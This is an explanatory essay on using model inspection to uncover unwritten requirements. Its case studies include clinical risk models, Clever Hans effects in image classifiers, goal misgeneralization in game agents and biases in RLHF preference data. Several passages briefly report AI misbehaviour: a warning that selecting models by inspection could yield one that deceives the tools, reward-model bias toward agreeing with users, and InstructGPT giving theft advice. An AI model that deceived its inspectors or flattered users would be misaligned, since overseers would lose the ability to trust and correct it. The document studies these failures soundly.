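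### Reading and editing an additive model

About 20 years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the project's datasets, which describes 14,199 patients by 46 features such as age, blood pressure and asthma. Of these patients, 10.86% died. The researchers trained a generalized additive model with some pairwise terms:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

E[y] is the expected outcome, here the probability of death p, and g converts it to log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). The constant β₀ sets the average risk. Each fⱼ is a curve that shows how one feature raises or lowers the log odds, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map that does the same for a pair of features. The model had 56 terms, one for each feature and 10 for pairs that the software chose from 1,035 candidates. On the 4,352 patients held back for testing, this readable model had an AUC of 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression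 (0.843), random forests (0.846) and boosted trees (0.849).

The curve for age, for example, is at about −0.25 for patients under 50 and rises to about +0.35 at 85. The model adds these values to the log odds of death, so a 10% risk (log odds of −2.2) becomes 8.0% for a patient under 50 and 13.6% for a patient aged 85.

The asthma term lowered the predicted risk, just as the rule had in the 1990s. An expert can set such a term to zero, or redraw it so asthma raises the predicted risk. Every term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one doesn't shift the average score. Software for making these edits came later. In a 2017 talk, *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, Caruana advises developers to keep suspicious features in the model during training and edit them afterwards. If they removed asthma beforehand, the model could presumably learn part of the same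 pattern from a related feature such as wheezing, where it would be harder to spot.

Reading the model's other terms revealed patterns that the 1990s team had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that early, aggressive care explains this too. The heart-rate curve looked odd because 91% of patients had a recorded rate of zero and none had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Zero apparently stood for any rate that seemed normal.

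### What the doctors needed to know

The model described the data correctly. It estimated

P(death | the patient's features, usual care)

but to decide whom to admit, the doctors needed

P(death | the patient's features, sent home)

An invented example shows how much the death rate in the data can differ from the risk without care. Suppose 95% of asthmatics get prompt, intensive care and 5% of them die, while the rest get none and 20% of them die. The death rate for asthmatics in the data would then be 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.75%, well below the overall 10.86%, although an asthmatic who is sent home faces a risk of 20%.

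Correcting the asthma term by hand is difficult. With the same numbers, if asthmatics were otherwise like other patients, the term would lower their log odds by about 0.69. Deleting it would give them the overall risk of 10.86%, still only about half their risk at home. To match that risk, the term would need to raise the log odds by about 0.72. A doctor may know that asthma should raise the risk but not by how much, and the curve doesn't show it either. Data from the few asthmatics who went without care might help, but if they were the mildest cases, their death rate would also be too low. Most other patients also received some care, so the rest of the model has the same problem to some degree.

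The project's purpose was clear from the start, but its training data recorded only who died. Neither the data nor the scoring included the requirement to predict a patient's risk without hospital care. This omission rested on the false assumption that recorded deaths show how dangerous an illness is when left untreated. Inspection revealed the problem first because the asthma rule improved the model's score on the test data. Changing one patient's asthma entry and comparing the predictions would also have revealed it, but only someone already thinking about asthma would have tried this. The team then accepted the doctors' objection and did not use the networks on patients.

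This case therefore does well on all three questions, though much of the story is one participant's recollection. The explanation about intensive care is also based on the doctors' judgement. The 2015 paper states it as fact, but Caruana qualified it with "probably" in 2017.

Whether the asthma effect is a fault depends on how the model is used. Caruana has since remarked that the unedited model would suit an insurer. An insurer setting prices wants to know how many asthmatics will die given the care they actually receive, so removing the asthma effect would make the model's predictions worse.

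### A tag on photographs of horses

Image classifiers have no named features to plot, so researchers often use heat maps. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts from the classifier's output f(x) and works backwards, dividing the output among the pixels so that their shares add up to it:

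Σ Rₚ = f(x)

Researchers compared two accurate classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs. For pictures of horses, a neural network's heat maps highlighted the horse and rider. An older type of classifier relied mostly on the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming their source. Cutting out the tag significantly weakened the older classifier's decision but left the network's almost unchanged. When the researchers pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older classifier's answer changed from car to horse. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the PASCAL challenge had overlooked the tags for many years.

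The neural network had a flaw of its own, which the researchers missed when they checked its heat maps by hand and found only after software had grouped similar maps. In one group of aeroplane pictures, the network was relying on the padding added to make the images square, which was mostly plain blue for aeroplanes. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

Inspection was the first to reveal the problems with both the tag and the padding, which test accuracy had not shown. But nobody learned anything new about what people want, because everyone already wanted a horse classifier to respond to horses. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest using such findings to improve a model or its data, which is repair rather than eliciting requirements. Researchers call these errors Clever Hans effects, after a horse that could supposedly count. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*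 (2024) reports that they are also widespread in models trained without labels.

### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

In *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems to test whether networks that detect pneumonia also work at other hospitals. A network trained on images from Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) had an AUC of 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

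Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's images, compared with 1.2% of NIH's. Ranking the images by source alone, with all of Mount Sinai's above all of NIH's, gave an AUC of 0.861. To test whether networks used this difference, the researchers trained more networks on groups of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from NIH, and varied how common pneumonia was in each half.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC on new images from these two | AUC on images from Indiana |
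|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the rates were equal, the network did about as well in Indiana as on the systems it had trained on. As the rates moved apart, it scored higher on those systems and lower in Indiana.

Zech and colleagues also published heat maps, but these come from a separate network that they trained to recognise the hospital system. That network identified 99.95% of NIH's images correctly, and the maps highlighted a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the picture. The maps show that an image can reveal where it came from, but they don't show that the pneumonia network used the token. The evidence that pneumonia networks used information about the hospital is their behaviour, reported in the table.

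Another network could distinguish Mount Sinai's emergency patients from its inpatients every time. The researchers understood why only after looking through the images by hand. The emergency department used another manufacturer's machines, and its images were stored with inverted colours.

This case gives little support to inspection as a way of finding requirements, because the researchers already wanted the networks to work at other hospitals, and a behavioural test showed that the networks didn't. To meet the same requirement, other researchers trained a classifier to ignore the direction from which an X-ray was taken, and it did better on images from outside hospitals (Janizek and Erion, 2020, *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*).

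### Dermatologists audit skin-lesion classifiers

Heat maps show which parts of an image influence a classifier's output, but they are poor at showing changes in colour or texture that cover the whole image. In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) used a different method to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. Two of the five were consumer smartphone apps.

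For each classifier, they trained a generative model to turn a photograph into two similar pictures, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. They designed the training so that the model would change only what affected the classifier's output. Two dermatologists then independently examined thousands of these pictures without knowing how the classifier had labeled them. For each pair, the dermatologists chose the picture that looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words.

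The most common difference was a darker lesion, which dermatologists also look for. But the classifiers also responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and the pinkness of the whole image. For one classifier, the dermatologists noted a difference in pinkness in 42% of pairs. To check this, the researchers changed the colour of 20,260 real images. A pinker tint lowered one classifier's melanoma score by as much as 0.17 and raised one app's score.

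Because the dermatologists could write down anything they noticed, nobody had to suspect a particular cue beforehand. However, they could report only differences they could see and name. The generative model also sometimes changed several things at once, so the researchers couldn't tell whether a classifier was reacting to darker skin or dimmer light. Colour was the only cue the researchers could test reliably by editing real images.

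DeGrave and colleagues call the dependence on lighting and colour balance almost certainly undesirable, but are less sure about the other cues. Brown spots on the surrounding skin are not in any established guideline for diagnosing melanoma, but they can be a sign of sun exposure, a risk factor, so a dermatologist might reasonably want a classifier to use them. The audit therefore produced a list of possible requirements that somebody still has to accept or reject. The classifiers had already done poorly on an independent set of photographs, and the audit identified the specific cues they were using. Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported that the audit "would give developers the chance to correct the problem", but this doesn't show whether any of them did.

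Behavioural tests can measure such faults too. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment with surgeons' ink marks, the cue that D'Amour and colleagues mentioned. A certified classifier correctly cleared 84.1% of harmless lesions without the marks and 45.8% with them.

### Cases from 2025 and 2026

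More recent methods examine a model's internal units or features directly, but they often find cues that researchers already knew about. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes a search of a melanoma network for units that matched either a checklist used by dermatologists or a list of misleading cues from earlier papers. The search found units for red skin, blue plasters and measuring scales, all of which were on the list of misleading cues. Red skin and plasters counted strongly against melanoma, and scales counted slightly in favour of it.

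In *From What to How* (2025), researchers trained a melanoma classifier on vectors that another model produced from skin images. They applied a sparse autoencoder to the image model and report that two of the most influential features responded to red or pink backgrounds. When they added red to the images, the share of melanomas that the classifier caught fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while the share of other lesions that it recognised rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

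The researchers then retrained the classifier while randomly varying the main red feature. This reduced the feature's influence and also reversed its effect, so that red now counted towards melanoma. They consider the reversal valid if the feature responds only to redness in the lesion itself. Here inspection found the influential features and led to a repair, but red skin was already a known problem by then, and researchers, rather than the model's users, made the repair.

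Sometimes the auditor is told the answer in advance. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), a language model examines the features of a sparse autoencoder trained on chest X-rays. It is told in a prompt that every patient with a collapsed lung in the training data also has a chest drain, so a classifier could detect the drain instead of the disease.

Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, tried not to depend on such suspicions. They began with an odd result from Xu and colleagues (2025): GPT-4o became better at judging lesions on dark skin and worse on light skin when prompts included a few example images. Janizek and colleagues found a similar pattern in an open model whose internals they could examine.

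Their method starts with the 20,000 most common English words and a list of dermatological terms. A second model scores how well each word fits each image. The researchers find the direction in the open model's activations that best predicts those scores, then measure how a small step in that direction changes the probability of the answer "malignant". With so many words, some would look important by chance, so they divide the usual 5% significance threshold by the number of words, which gives 0.0000025 for 20,000 words. They treat the words that pass as hypotheses and test them by editing images.

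They also tried the method on artificial images where they knew what the model relied on. It correctly identified the direction of a misleading feature's effect 92% of the time, compared with 18% for a method that used only correlations between words and outputs. It did not work for features defined by position in the image, which heat maps handle well.

The list of words is so long that nobody needs to guess the cue, which improves on searching for known faults. In this case, though, the researchers saw the behaviour before they inspected the model, and people already wanted classifiers to work on all skin tones. Inspection helped the researchers look for the cause.

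Few cases lead to a repaired model. *CAMEO* (2026), which describes a method for training skin classifiers, notes that people use explanation tools almost exclusively to interpret finished models, not to correct them.

### The failures that nobody publishes

Teams published all these cases because they found something. Suppose 100 teams inspect their models, 40 of the models have a serious hidden fault, and 10 teams find theirs and publish. Readers would see 10 successes and no failures, even though inspection missed 30 of the 40 faults.

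Nobody knows the real figures, but later checks have uncovered some misses. The rules from the 1990s didn't reveal the patterns for chest pain and lung disease, and Lapuschkin and colleagues overlooked the padding when they read the heat maps by hand.

*Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes a more serious example involving networks that detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Several groups of developers had each published one to three heat maps as part of their evaluation. DeGrave and colleagues trained similar networks on similar data, in which the positive and negative images came from different sources. The AUC was 0.99 on new images from the same sources but 0.76 on images from elsewhere. A more thorough inspection showed that the networks relied partly on text markers and the edges of the images. If a developer publishes two reassuring heat maps, a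 reader would not count the inspection as a failure unless someone else found the fault.

Most of the published cases also come from people who develop inspection methods and can choose examples that suit them. In a 2024 interview with the North Carolina Medical Journal, Caruana said that every model ever trained on medical data had learned half a dozen things that were wrong for its intended use. That may be nearly true for hospital records, where treatment affects almost every outcome, but it is his impression from experience rather than a count.

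Inspection can also find things that aren't there. Rahman and colleagues built an audit in which a generative model varies one feature of a skin lesion at a time, such as its pigmentation or a bluish veil. To test it, they trained classifiers to each detect one known feature and checked whether the audit identified that feature. The audit failed to reach the pass mark they had set beforehand. For the classifier trained to detect a bluish veil, other features had larger effects than the veil did.

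The cause was a badly designed test. Only 41 of 33,126 images had a clear veil, so the images labelled "high" and "low" differed more in their blood vessels than in the veil. After the researchers matched the two groups on the other features, the audit identified the right feature in all 16 classifiers. This result covers four features that the generative model could control well enough. An older method, which uses directions in the activations as Janizek and colleagues' method does, succeeded in 11 of the 16.

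Rahman and colleagues also audited 18 classifiers that they had trained on shuffled labels, which left no real pattern to find. These classifiers showed statistically significant effects too. The genuine melanoma classifiers differed only in the size of their response, which was about four times as large for pigmentation.

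## Case reports from game-playing agents

Video games make it easier to check what a model has learned, because researchers choose the goal and can rearrange the game afterwards. In CoinRun, an agent (a program that chooses actions) starts at the left of each level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. It learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and training strengthens the ones that lead to reward. The only reward is 10 points for collecting the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels that all had the coin at the right-hand end, then moved it to random places. The agents still dodged the obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

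### Two definitions of goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues use the term "goal misgeneralization" for cases where an agent trained to maximise a reward R earns little in a changed environment because it still acts capably but appears to be maximising a different reward, R′. If the agent gets stuck or acts at random, the failure is one of capability instead.

To make "appears to be maximising" exact, they compare two explanations of a trajectory τ, the sequence of situations and actions in one run:

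p_agt(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible rewards R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

A device is a rule for choosing actions that isn't directed at any goal, and η is the weight that each reward or device gets before anyone has watched the agent. Goal misgeneralization occurs if the agent earns little reward in the new environment and its behaviour τ is, on average, more probable for a goal-directed agent than for a device (p_agt(τ) > p_dev(τ)). In a small grid world, the formula gave a probability of 0.9999 that an agent walking to its goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for an agent that got stuck when its starting point moved. The sums soon become too large to compute, so for CoinRun the researchers proposed a goal and checked that the behaviour fitted it.

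*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a broader definition that also covers systems trained without rewards. Under its definition, a model is capable of a task if a little tuning would make it do the task well, and its behaviour is consistent with a goal if it does the task that goal calls for well without tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in a new setting, the model is capable of the intended goal but its behaviour is consistent only with some other goal. This excludes an agent that could not reach a moved coin even after a little tuning.

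Both definitions depend on behaviour. Shah and colleagues add that a goal, as they define it, need not be represented inside the network, so an inspector may find nothing there that corresponds to it.

### Was the specification correct?

Shah and colleagues argue that this failure can occur even under a correct specification. They distinguish the ideal objective (what the designers have in mind), the design objective (what they use to build the system, such as a reward function) and the revealed objective (what best describes the system's behaviour). A bad reward makes the design objective differ from the ideal one, whereas in goal misgeneralization the behaviour differs from the design objective. The two failures also differ in score, since an agent that exploits a bad reward scores highly on it, while the CoinRun agent scored badly once the coin had moved.

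CoinRun's reward function was correct, since it rewards the agent for getting the coin wherever the coin is. But what an agent learns also depends on the training levels, and in those levels getting the coin always coincided with reaching the end. If the programmers had instead given 10 points for reaching the right-hand end, the agents would have received practically the same rewards at the same moments, and training would have produced much the same agents. The rewards therefore could not show which of the two goals the programmers meant.

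The reward function therefore specified "get the coin", but the training levels did not distinguish that goal from others. By the first of the three case questions, the requirement was written but unmet, because anyone could have read it in the code. Changing the levels largely closed the gap. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of training levels had randomly placed coins. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

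In an invented case from Shah and colleagues, the specification consists only of examples. An assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. Alice strongly prefers non-stop flights, dislikes flying at night and likes low prices. The assistant scores each flight with a weighted sum of its cost, its number of stops and whether it is at night (1 or 0). Alice's true weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights, but the assistant learns 1, −5 and 2.

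| Flight | Cost | Stops | At night | Score with Alice's weights | Score with learned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First trip, booked | 7 | 0 | Yes | −10 | 9 |
| First trip, rejected | 4 | 1 | Yes | −12 | 1 |
| First trip, rejected | 8 | 1 | No | −13 | 3 |
| Second trip, booked | 8 | 0 | Yes | −11 | 10 |
| Second trip, rejected | 5 | 1 | Yes | −13 | 2 |
| Second trip, rejected | 7 | 1 | No | −12 | 2 |

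Both sets of weights give the booked flight the highest score each time. The assistant has learned to favour expensive night flights, and on the next trip it books the worst flight available. Every example was correct, but none showed that Alice likes low prices, so that requirement was unwritten. Inspection would work well here because anyone can see the positive weight on cost before the assistant books anything.

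The language model Gopher failed despite a written instruction to give the value of an expression once all the variables were known. Its prompt also included ten examples, each with two unknowns. When the expression was 6 + 2, the model output "What's 6?" before answering.

Not everyone accepts that a specification can be correct in such cases. *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* argues that if training optimises what it was given, any failure to generalise from training to use comes from what the designers specified. *On the confusion between inner and outer misalignment* suggests that designers should decide which requirements the reward function must express and which they expect the training process to supply. That seems sensible, but designers can't make this decision about a requirement they haven't thought of.

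*Outer vs inner misalignment* (2022) points out that if the new setting is very different from training, there may be several reasonable ways to extend the original reward to it. Shah and colleagues had a similar problem with InstructGPT, a language model trained on human ratings, which gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. They could not tell whether this was goal misgeneralization, because the raters were told to put helpfulness ahead of harmlessness and might have preferred such an answer.

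Another of Langosco and colleagues' experiments shows a gap in the specification more clearly than CoinRun does. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time in 102 trials, leaving out those where the red line blocked the way. The reward function had never had to distinguish colour from shape, and the researchers call the choice a misgeneralization only if the agent was meant to collect lines. The test showed that the specification left open whether colour or shape mattered, but nobody needed to settle that, so the test didn't lead to a new requirement.

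### What inspection of a CoinRun agent missed

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines an agent trained on ordinary CoinRun levels. The agent's network takes one 64 × 64 image at a time and outputs probabilities for the next action, along with a value, which is roughly its estimate of the chance of completing the level.

They measured how much each activation in a hidden layer contributed to the value. If a is the list of activations and F(a) is the value that the rest of the network computes from them, the contribution of activation i is

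aᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂F(αa)/∂aᵢ dα

The integral averages the value's sensitivity to that activation as all the activations rise together from zero to their actual levels. The contributions add up to F(a) − F(0). The researchers then combined the activations into a few features and named each one after the parts of the screen that activated it most, such as buzzsaws, enemies and coins. Coins usually raised the value and enemies usually lowered it. The network once misclassified a curved yellow-brown shape in the background as a coin, and the value rose from 95% to 98%.

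To check the names, Hilton and colleagues edited the weights so that later layers no longer received a chosen feature. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what caused the failures.

| Network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
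| Without the feature for enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

The edits mostly affected what the researchers had aimed at, which is good evidence that the names were accurate. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible, the original network hit a buzzsaw in 32.20% of levels. But the edited network hit visible buzzsaws less often than that, so it must still have had other ways of detecting them.

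None of this predicted that an agent would ignore a moved coin, though Hilton and colleagues came close. They noted that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level, so if the value should rise by 2% there, the network could add 1% for each, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall. They offered this as a possible reason why some contributions had an unexpected sign, but did not ask what would happen if the coin and the wall were separated. Other researchers later ran the same published network on levels with moved coins, and it also ignored them. Their version of the game differed slightly in other ways, but the result is still a problem for inspection, because someone who had checked the coin feature to make sure that the agent was pursuing coins would have been falsely reassured.

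Langosco and colleagues inspected their agent after seeing it fail. Across 950 images, the agent's value estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. The estimate was highest when the agent was touching the end wall, which suggested that its goal was to reach the wall. When they tested this by letting the agent pass through the wall, it kept moving right in all 114 trials, so "move right" describes its actions better than "reach the wall". The value estimate and the actions had generalised differently, so someone who inspected only the value estimate would have identified the wrong goal.

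Hilton and colleagues also suggest that readable features tend to form only for things that vary during training. Two researchers judged 70% to 96% of features interpretable in networks trained on 100,000 levels, compared with 4% to 53% in networks trained on 100 levels. Hilton and colleagues call the idea highly unproven, and the judges could sometimes guess which kind of network they were looking at. If the idea is right, inspection may be weakest in the cases that most need it. The coin never moved in the training levels, so they left open whether the goal was the coin or its position, and the network may have no readable feature that separates the two.

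### Finding the cheese in a maze

In another of Langosco and colleagues' games, a mouse looks for cheese in a maze. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues studied one of the trained networks, which has 3.5 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right of the maze. They chose this network because they already knew that it often headed for that corner when the cheese was elsewhere, so they did not discover the failure through inspection.

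The researchers first studied the network's behaviour in about 5,000 mazes where the mouse had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. They could predict whether it would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from the fork in the path to the cheese, and the walking distance from the fork to the cheese. "Goes to the corner" was therefore too simple a description of this network.

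The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations. Mini and colleagues looked at these grids and found 11 channels that tracked the position of the cheese. To test this, they replaced the activations in those channels with ones from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

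The researchers could also redirect the mouse by setting one activation out of 32,768 to a large positive value, which often sent the mouse to the matching part of the maze. This worked less well for places far from the route to the top-right corner. Moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers had not found.

The researchers had less success with the corner. They computed a vector (a list of changes to the activations) and found that adding it made the mouse more likely to go there, but subtracting it did not make the mouse less likely to. Inspection thus gave them a fairly detailed account of the intended goal but told them much less about the unintended one.

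Expectations also misled the team. In their first report, *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (March 2023), they admitted that they had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and so dismissed mazes that didn't fit as exceptions. They later decided that the mouse's goals were richer. They had tried to guard against hindsight by recording predictions during the project. Alex Turner, who supervised the project and writes online as TurnTrout, also invited public forecasts in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results* before releasing any findings. One reader gave a 99% probability to the option that the mouse had "something else weirder" than one goal or several.

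### Colour, shape and the green channel

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined the agent that chose a yellow gem over a red line. The agent seemed to have learned its goal's colour and ignored the shape. But they noticed that shrinking the picture for the agent had made lines invisible about half the time and gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze without this problem, which cut training from about 40 hours to 40 minutes, and trained over 1,000 agents.

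The first 100 agents learned to reach a yellow line and differed only in their random seeds. Most of them strongly preferred a yellow gem to a red line, as before. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many chose the line, as if they had learned the shape.

The explanation is that a computer stores each picture as a red, a green and a blue channel, and yellow is bright in both red and green. An agent can therefore find a yellow line using either channel. A green line looks exactly like the old goal to an agent that uses the green channel, but it is much harder to see for one that uses the red channel, which goes for the gem instead. Which channel an agent learned to use depended on its random seed.

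This explanation predicts that agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer a yellow gem to a red line, because in both cases only the first object is bright in the green channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on a plain black background and found that one preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the other. But one agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may also have learned something about shape.

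The study changed the description of the goal from "yellow things" or "lines" to something like "whatever is bright in the green channel". This matters for elicitation because a designer who saw only the first results might have asked stakeholders whether colour or shape should count, then picked an agent that seemed to have learned the right one. Many of the agents had learned neither colour nor shape in the sense that people would mean. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found this by retraining agents and testing them on new pairs of objects. They looked at how the pictures were encoded, not at the inside of any network, so their result supports careful behavioural testing more than it supports inspection.

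Some unusual agents appeared only in large samples. Among 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one was highly capable and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek warn that an explanation of one trained model may not hold if the model is retrained with another seed. In 2025, Lockfisch and colleagues showed with medical classifiers that the seed can also matter for real images.

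### From small networks to larger ones

These are early results on small networks. Gopher has 280 billion parameters, 80,000 times as many as the maze network, and nobody could look through a model of that size channel by channel. Training hundreds of copies of a leading model to compare their habits is also impractical. In more recent work on larger models, researchers have sometimes still started with a model's behaviour and inspected its internals afterwards, as Janizek and colleagues did in their work on skin tone.

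Shah and colleagues hope inspection will let developers select models that produce good outputs for good reasons, rather than judge them by their outputs alone. They warn that selecting models this way could also produce one that deceives the inspection tools.

They also point out that many things stay fixed throughout training, as the coin's position did. In one of their invented examples, an assistant that learned to arrange Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic keeps booking restaurants when she would rather meet by video call, because her wish to avoid infection had never come up during training. Developers could look for such requirements by listing what never varied in their training data and asking stakeholders what they would want if it did. This doesn't require access to the model's internals, but the list will be incomplete. In 2019, for example, few people would have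 listed the absence of a pandemic.

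## Inspection of language models and the preference data behind them

CoinRun's designers could write their reward in a line of code, but nobody can write one that way for good answers to questions about grief or a family holiday, so developers of language models collect comparisons. A person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training pushes the model towards answers like those people picked. These choices are part of the model's specification, although the people who made them rarely had to explain them.

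### How choices become a specification

Developers usually start by training a reward model, a network that reads a prompt x and an answer and outputs a score R. The standard formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, turns two scores into a prediction of which answer people will choose:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(R(x, A) − R(x, B))

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) converts any number into a probability. Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. An answer that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% chance, and one that scores 2 higher has an 88% chance. Training adjusts R to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, and the developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language model on the choices directly.

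Suppose the housing association's staff choose between pairs of draft replies to tenants. If they tend to pick drafts that name a repair date, the reward model will score dates highly, and the language model may start promising dates that no plumber has agreed to. The staff wanted reliable dates, but their choices showed only that they preferred drafts with dates. If both drafts in every pair include the emergency phone number, the choices contain no information about whether the number matters.

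Researchers already know of several flaws in reward models. *BiasReducer* (2026) lists biases toward length, formatting, confidence and agreement with the user, at the expense of correctness. To find unwritten requirements, however, developers need a method that doesn't start from a list of known flaws.

### Describing what people chose

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, analysed seven public sets of comparisons without deciding beforehand which preferences to look for. They first examined how the two answers in a pair tend to differ, since a dataset can measure a preference only where the answers vary, and then which of these differences predict people's choices.

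The method converts each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. Subtracting one answer's embedding from the other's gives a list of differences that people can't interpret. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses this list as 32 features, of which only about four are active for a typical pair. Each feature's sign shows the direction of the difference. If a feature tracks emojis, for example, a positive value means that answer A uses more of them than answer B.

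A language model then reads five pairs with large values of a feature and describes how the answers differ. A second model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the second model's judgments correlate significantly with the feature's values. On average, about 20 of the 32 descriptions passed this test. When the researchers replaced the autoencoder with principal component analysis, an older way of summarising data, only about five did.

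Finally, a logistic regression estimates how each feature relates to people's choices:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here z is the feature's value and ℓ is the difference in word count between the answers. People often favour longer answers, so without ℓ a feature could look popular just because it correlates with length. The researchers convert β into a change in win rate, which is how much more or less often an answer wins when it has more of the feature than the other answer.

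| Dataset | What the answer does | Change in win rate (percentage points) | How often the feature occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Community Alignment | Suggests actions instead of a change of mindset | +17 | 15% |
| HH-RLHF | Helps with a violent or illegal request instead of refusing | −14 | 9% |
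| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects the question | −14 | 23% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14 | 20% |
| Reddit | Uses informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |

The researchers shuffled the order of the answers, so a 31-point drop means that the refusing answer won roughly 35% of the time when both answers were the same length. On LMArena, a website where users compare chatbots, the pairs with the largest values typically contained a proper refusal of a toxic request and an answer that complied. Annotators for HH-RLHF, a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, tended to choose the refusal. Developers often mix datasets like these, which trains the resulting model on contradictory requirements that nobody wrote down.

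The features also show what a dataset cannot measure. Annotators for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. Community Alignment's answers came from one model instructed to express diverse values, and they differed more in content. Developers can check how answers differ before paying anyone to choose between them. This partly automates a step suggested in the work on game-playing agents, which is to list what never varies in the training data.

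### How far to trust the descriptions

To estimate how much of people's preferences four active features per pair can capture, Movva and colleagues compared the features with a reward model trained on the full text. On average across five datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's improvement over chance, as measured by AUC. The share was 93% for LMArena but only 30% for HH-RLHF, so the features miss most of what predicts choices in HH-RLHF.

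Some of Community Alignment's annotators had explained their choices in writing, which allowed another check. A language model judged that 60.4% of 5,000 explanations matched at least one of the four active features, compared with 33.3% for four inactive features picked at random. The gap is clear evidence that the features are related to people's reasons, but a third is a high rate for random features, which suggests that many descriptions are broad or that the judge was lenient.

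Using only 32 features may also miss some forgotten requirements. With 128 features, a smaller share were distinct and well described, and predictions of people's choices did not improve, but on Community Alignment the number of distinct features rose from 24 to 72. A preference that rarely affects a choice adds little to predictive accuracy, but it could still be a requirement that nobody wrote down.

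The sustainability result shows how much interpretation a feature can need. After reading examples, the researchers concluded that the answers brought up sustainability where it wasn't relevant. The method could not have shown this by itself, because it uses embeddings of the answers without the prompts. Dislike of environmentalism seems a less likely explanation, because 75% of the annotators describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The researchers' explanation is plausible but may be incomplete, since the strength of the effect also varied with annotators' politics and country.

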